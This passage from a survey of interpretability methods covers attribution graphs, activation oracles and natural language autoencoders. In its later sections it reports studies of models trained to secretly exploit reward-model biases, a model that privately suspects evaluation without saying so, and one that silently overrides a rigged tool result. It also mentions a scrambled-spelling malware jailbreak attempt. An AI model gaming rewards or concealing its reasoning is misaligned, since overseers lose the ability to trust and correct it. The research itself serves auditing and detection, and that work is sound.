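Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their simplified graph has two chains that meet at the answer:

- Dallas → Texas → say Austin
- capital → say a capital → say Austin

The model also uses a shortcut that bypasses "Texas".

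The researchers then changed these features in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. When the researchers inhibited "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap resembles an interchange intervention and is the best evidence for the middle step, because the new answer depends on which state the researchers substituted. *ADAG* reports that other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B.

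Does "say Austin" need both chains, or would one be enough? The arrows can't settle this. Suppose "Texas" contributes 3 to the feature and "say a capital" contributes 2:

| Change | Input to "say Austin" | Active if the threshold is 4 ("and") | Active if the threshold is 1 ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 2 = 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Remove "Texas" | 0 + 2 = 2 | No | Yes |
| Remove "say a capital" | 3 + 0 = 3 | No | Yes |
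| Reverse "Texas" | −3 + 2 = −1 | No | No |
| Reverse "say a capital" | 3 − 2 = 1 | No | No |

With either threshold, the graph shows arrows of 3 and 2. Removing one group at a time would distinguish "and" from "or". But Lindsey and colleagues inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which in this example turns the downstream feature off with either threshold. Their results show that both groups matter, but not that the model needs both.

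### What the graphs leave out

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from that quarter.

Frozen attention patterns are a major reason for the failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to "Sally" in the answer. It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War likewise doesn't show how the model selected the correct answer, 1945.

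The missing part is an interaction. The score that determines how much one token attends to another is a sum over pairs of features:

attention score = Σ (feature at the current token × feature at the earlier token × weight of the pair)

For example, the feature "this word is 'Aunt'" might have a value of 2 at the current token, and "the previous word was 'Aunt'" might have a value of 3 at "Sally". With a weight of 1, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 to the score. If either feature is absent, the pair adds nothing, so the multiplication acts as an "and". Freezing the pattern makes the result a constant.

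In July 2025, Anthropic researchers added pairs of features from two tokens to their graphs. This makes the graphs more complex, since 100 active features at each token make 10,000 pairs. In a later example, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Their graph showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before using the tool, and that it attended more strongly to this answer than to the tool's result.

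Error nodes hide other steps. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led the model to refuse. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which makes "not" hard to express. For instance, familiar names switch off the model's "can't answer" features. This helps explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the inactive features don't appear in the graph unless a researcher adds them.

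The arrows may also represent the original model inaccurately. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original model and to local replacement models, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably in later layers.

The names researchers give to features can be wrong too, even in simple arithmetic. A feature that adds up its inputs can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the two pairs of sums provide the same total input. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore has intermediate features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. From example texts alone, the researchers mistook this feature for "the sum ends in 5". They corrected the name after testing all 10,000 sums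 of two numbers below 100, but such exhaustive testing isn't possible for a concept such as "harmful request".

Anthropic released its graph tools for openly available models in May 2025, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A sentence can express relations that a list of labels leaves out, such as who is deceiving whom. Training data is hard to get because nobody has a collection of activation vectors paired with correct descriptions.

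Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, first posted in 2024, created such data by giving a model instructions whose effects they knew. The procedure has three steps:

1. Put an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", before an ordinary prompt, and record the model's activations.
2. Have another language model write questions and answers about the instruction, for instance about the assistant's tone.
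3. Insert the activations into a copy of the original model, and train the copy to give the right answers.

The trained copy generates the descriptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists generalisation beyond the training data as one of the method's challenges. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method from the released code and trained model.

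Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task that needs no human labels, predicting the words before or after the activations. One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The describer had learned only from the original model, and the secret word did not appear in the prompt. The describer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

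The oracles nearly always give an answer, even when there is little evidence for one. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training data, mainly by adding questions about a model's subsequent reasoning. The overall score on their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Asking repeatedly also helped. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases.

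### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

Suppose a describer receives a model's activations from the sentence "My name is Maria Silva" and outputs that the person comes from Brazil. The original model may have represented Brazil, or the describer may have recovered only the name from the activations and inferred the country from the name. Researchers call this second possibility text inversion.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first checked whether the usual tests require activations. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA method averaged 64%, the same as the ordinary model given only the text. With Ministral 8B, the ordinary model given only the text did better, at 68% against 61%. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's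 activations, and answers based on the reconstructed text were often as accurate as those based directly on the activations.

They then taught a model facts about imaginary people and questioned a describer that hadn't learned those facts. The table gives the results for country of origin.

| What the model had learned | Text only | LatentQA method |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the names | 36% | 72% |
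| The same countries, shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Invented countries | 0% | 0% |

The describer did well only when stereotypes about names pointed to the right answer. In the reverse experiment, the describer had learned the invented facts and the model had not. A faithful describer would never have given the invented answers, but this one gave them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but all of them came from the describer rather than the model.

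Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own version of the data. Accuracy averaged about 14% on open models, compared with 5% for an untrained describer, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Broader training therefore seems to help a describer recover facts that are in neither the text nor its own weights, though it still misses most of them.

A cleaner control keeps the text fixed and changes the model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three modified copies of one model each had a different secret word. The same describer read their activations on identical text and gave three different answers, which text inversion can't explain.

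### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation vector h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into a vector ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ, so they need no questions with known answers. They first train the pair on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. They then use reinforcement learning to reward texts that lead to better reconstructions, with a penalty for drifting too far from the initial writing style.

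The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is R² applied to vectors. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean vector, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. In May 2026, the Claude versions reached 0.6 to 0.8, up from 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial summaries.

The text can be false even when reconstruction is good, for the same reason that a car can stop correctly while its symbols are wrong. If the verbaliser always swaps "dogs" and "recipes", the reconstructor can learn to reverse the swap without changing the reconstruction error. In a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a pair that started from deliberately implausible summaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normally trained pair, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. With normal summaries, the plausible share fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Reconstruction alone evidently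 does little to keep words tied to their usual meanings.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, so little of the information depends on the exact wording. But this test would miss a code that consistently swaps one topic for another, since a paraphrase of a false statement about dogs is still about dogs. Deleting claims one at a time gives better evidence. On average, removing a true claim about the input harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, although the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims.

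The descriptions still contain many false details. One might correctly identify the subject as a Korean dynasty but name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims are more reliable when they recur at several neighbouring tokens.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the descriptions add anything to the text itself. Qwen3-8B had to identify traits such as a blogger's age or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text. Descriptions that only repeated the text wouldn't produce this advantage.

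In one test, AI agents audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It had also been trained to exploit those biases secretly. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find this root cause without seeing the training data. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights already contained traces of the documents, and its descriptions may reflect that knowledge rather than the content of the activations. Such descriptions are useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but they are weaker evidence that a particular activation represented the biases when the model gave a particular answer.

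### Beliefs and goals as whole propositions

The Dallas graph contains "Dallas" and "Texas" but no statement that Dallas is in Texas. The arrow between them could reflect that belief or just an association between words that often occur together. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes explaining AI systems through propositional attitudes, such as believing that Dallas is in Texas or wanting to name the capital of Texas. As a concrete challenge, he suggests a "thought logging" system that would take a full description of an AI system's computation and, where relevant, its surroundings, and produce a running list of the AI system's attitudes. Extended versions would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

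Sentence descriptions come closest to this format, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to look for one proposition, that the model is being evaluated. They read descriptions from 50 tokens in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and marked a response if any description expressed this belief. They marked 4% of responses in ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never said it suspected an evaluation. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate. The rate can be used to compare situations, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model holds the belief. For example, a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model considers an evaluation 20% likely.

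One objection to propositional interpretability is that language models may not have beliefs or goals. Chalmers allows for a broader class of "generalized" attitudes, so a log could record states that only partly resemble human ones. But this looser definition makes it harder to say when an entry is wrong. Chalmers acknowledges that even for people, thought logging is limited, piecemeal and based largely on behaviour, so there is no established standard to copy.

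A complete log might also have no natural stopping point. A model that believes Dallas is in Texas might count as believing that Dallas isn't in Ohio, Utah or Peru. Whoever writes the log has to decide which of these propositions the model represents and which follow from others. On Smolensky's view, an exact sentence may also only approximate a state that varies with context.

A description that mentions a reward for even numbers also doesn't show whether the model believes in the reward, wants it or has only read about it. Changing the model's activations can help distinguish these possibilities. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the edit into a change in the activations, and applied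 it to the model. It gave odd numbers much more often, as one would expect if it had believed in the reward and acted on it. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.
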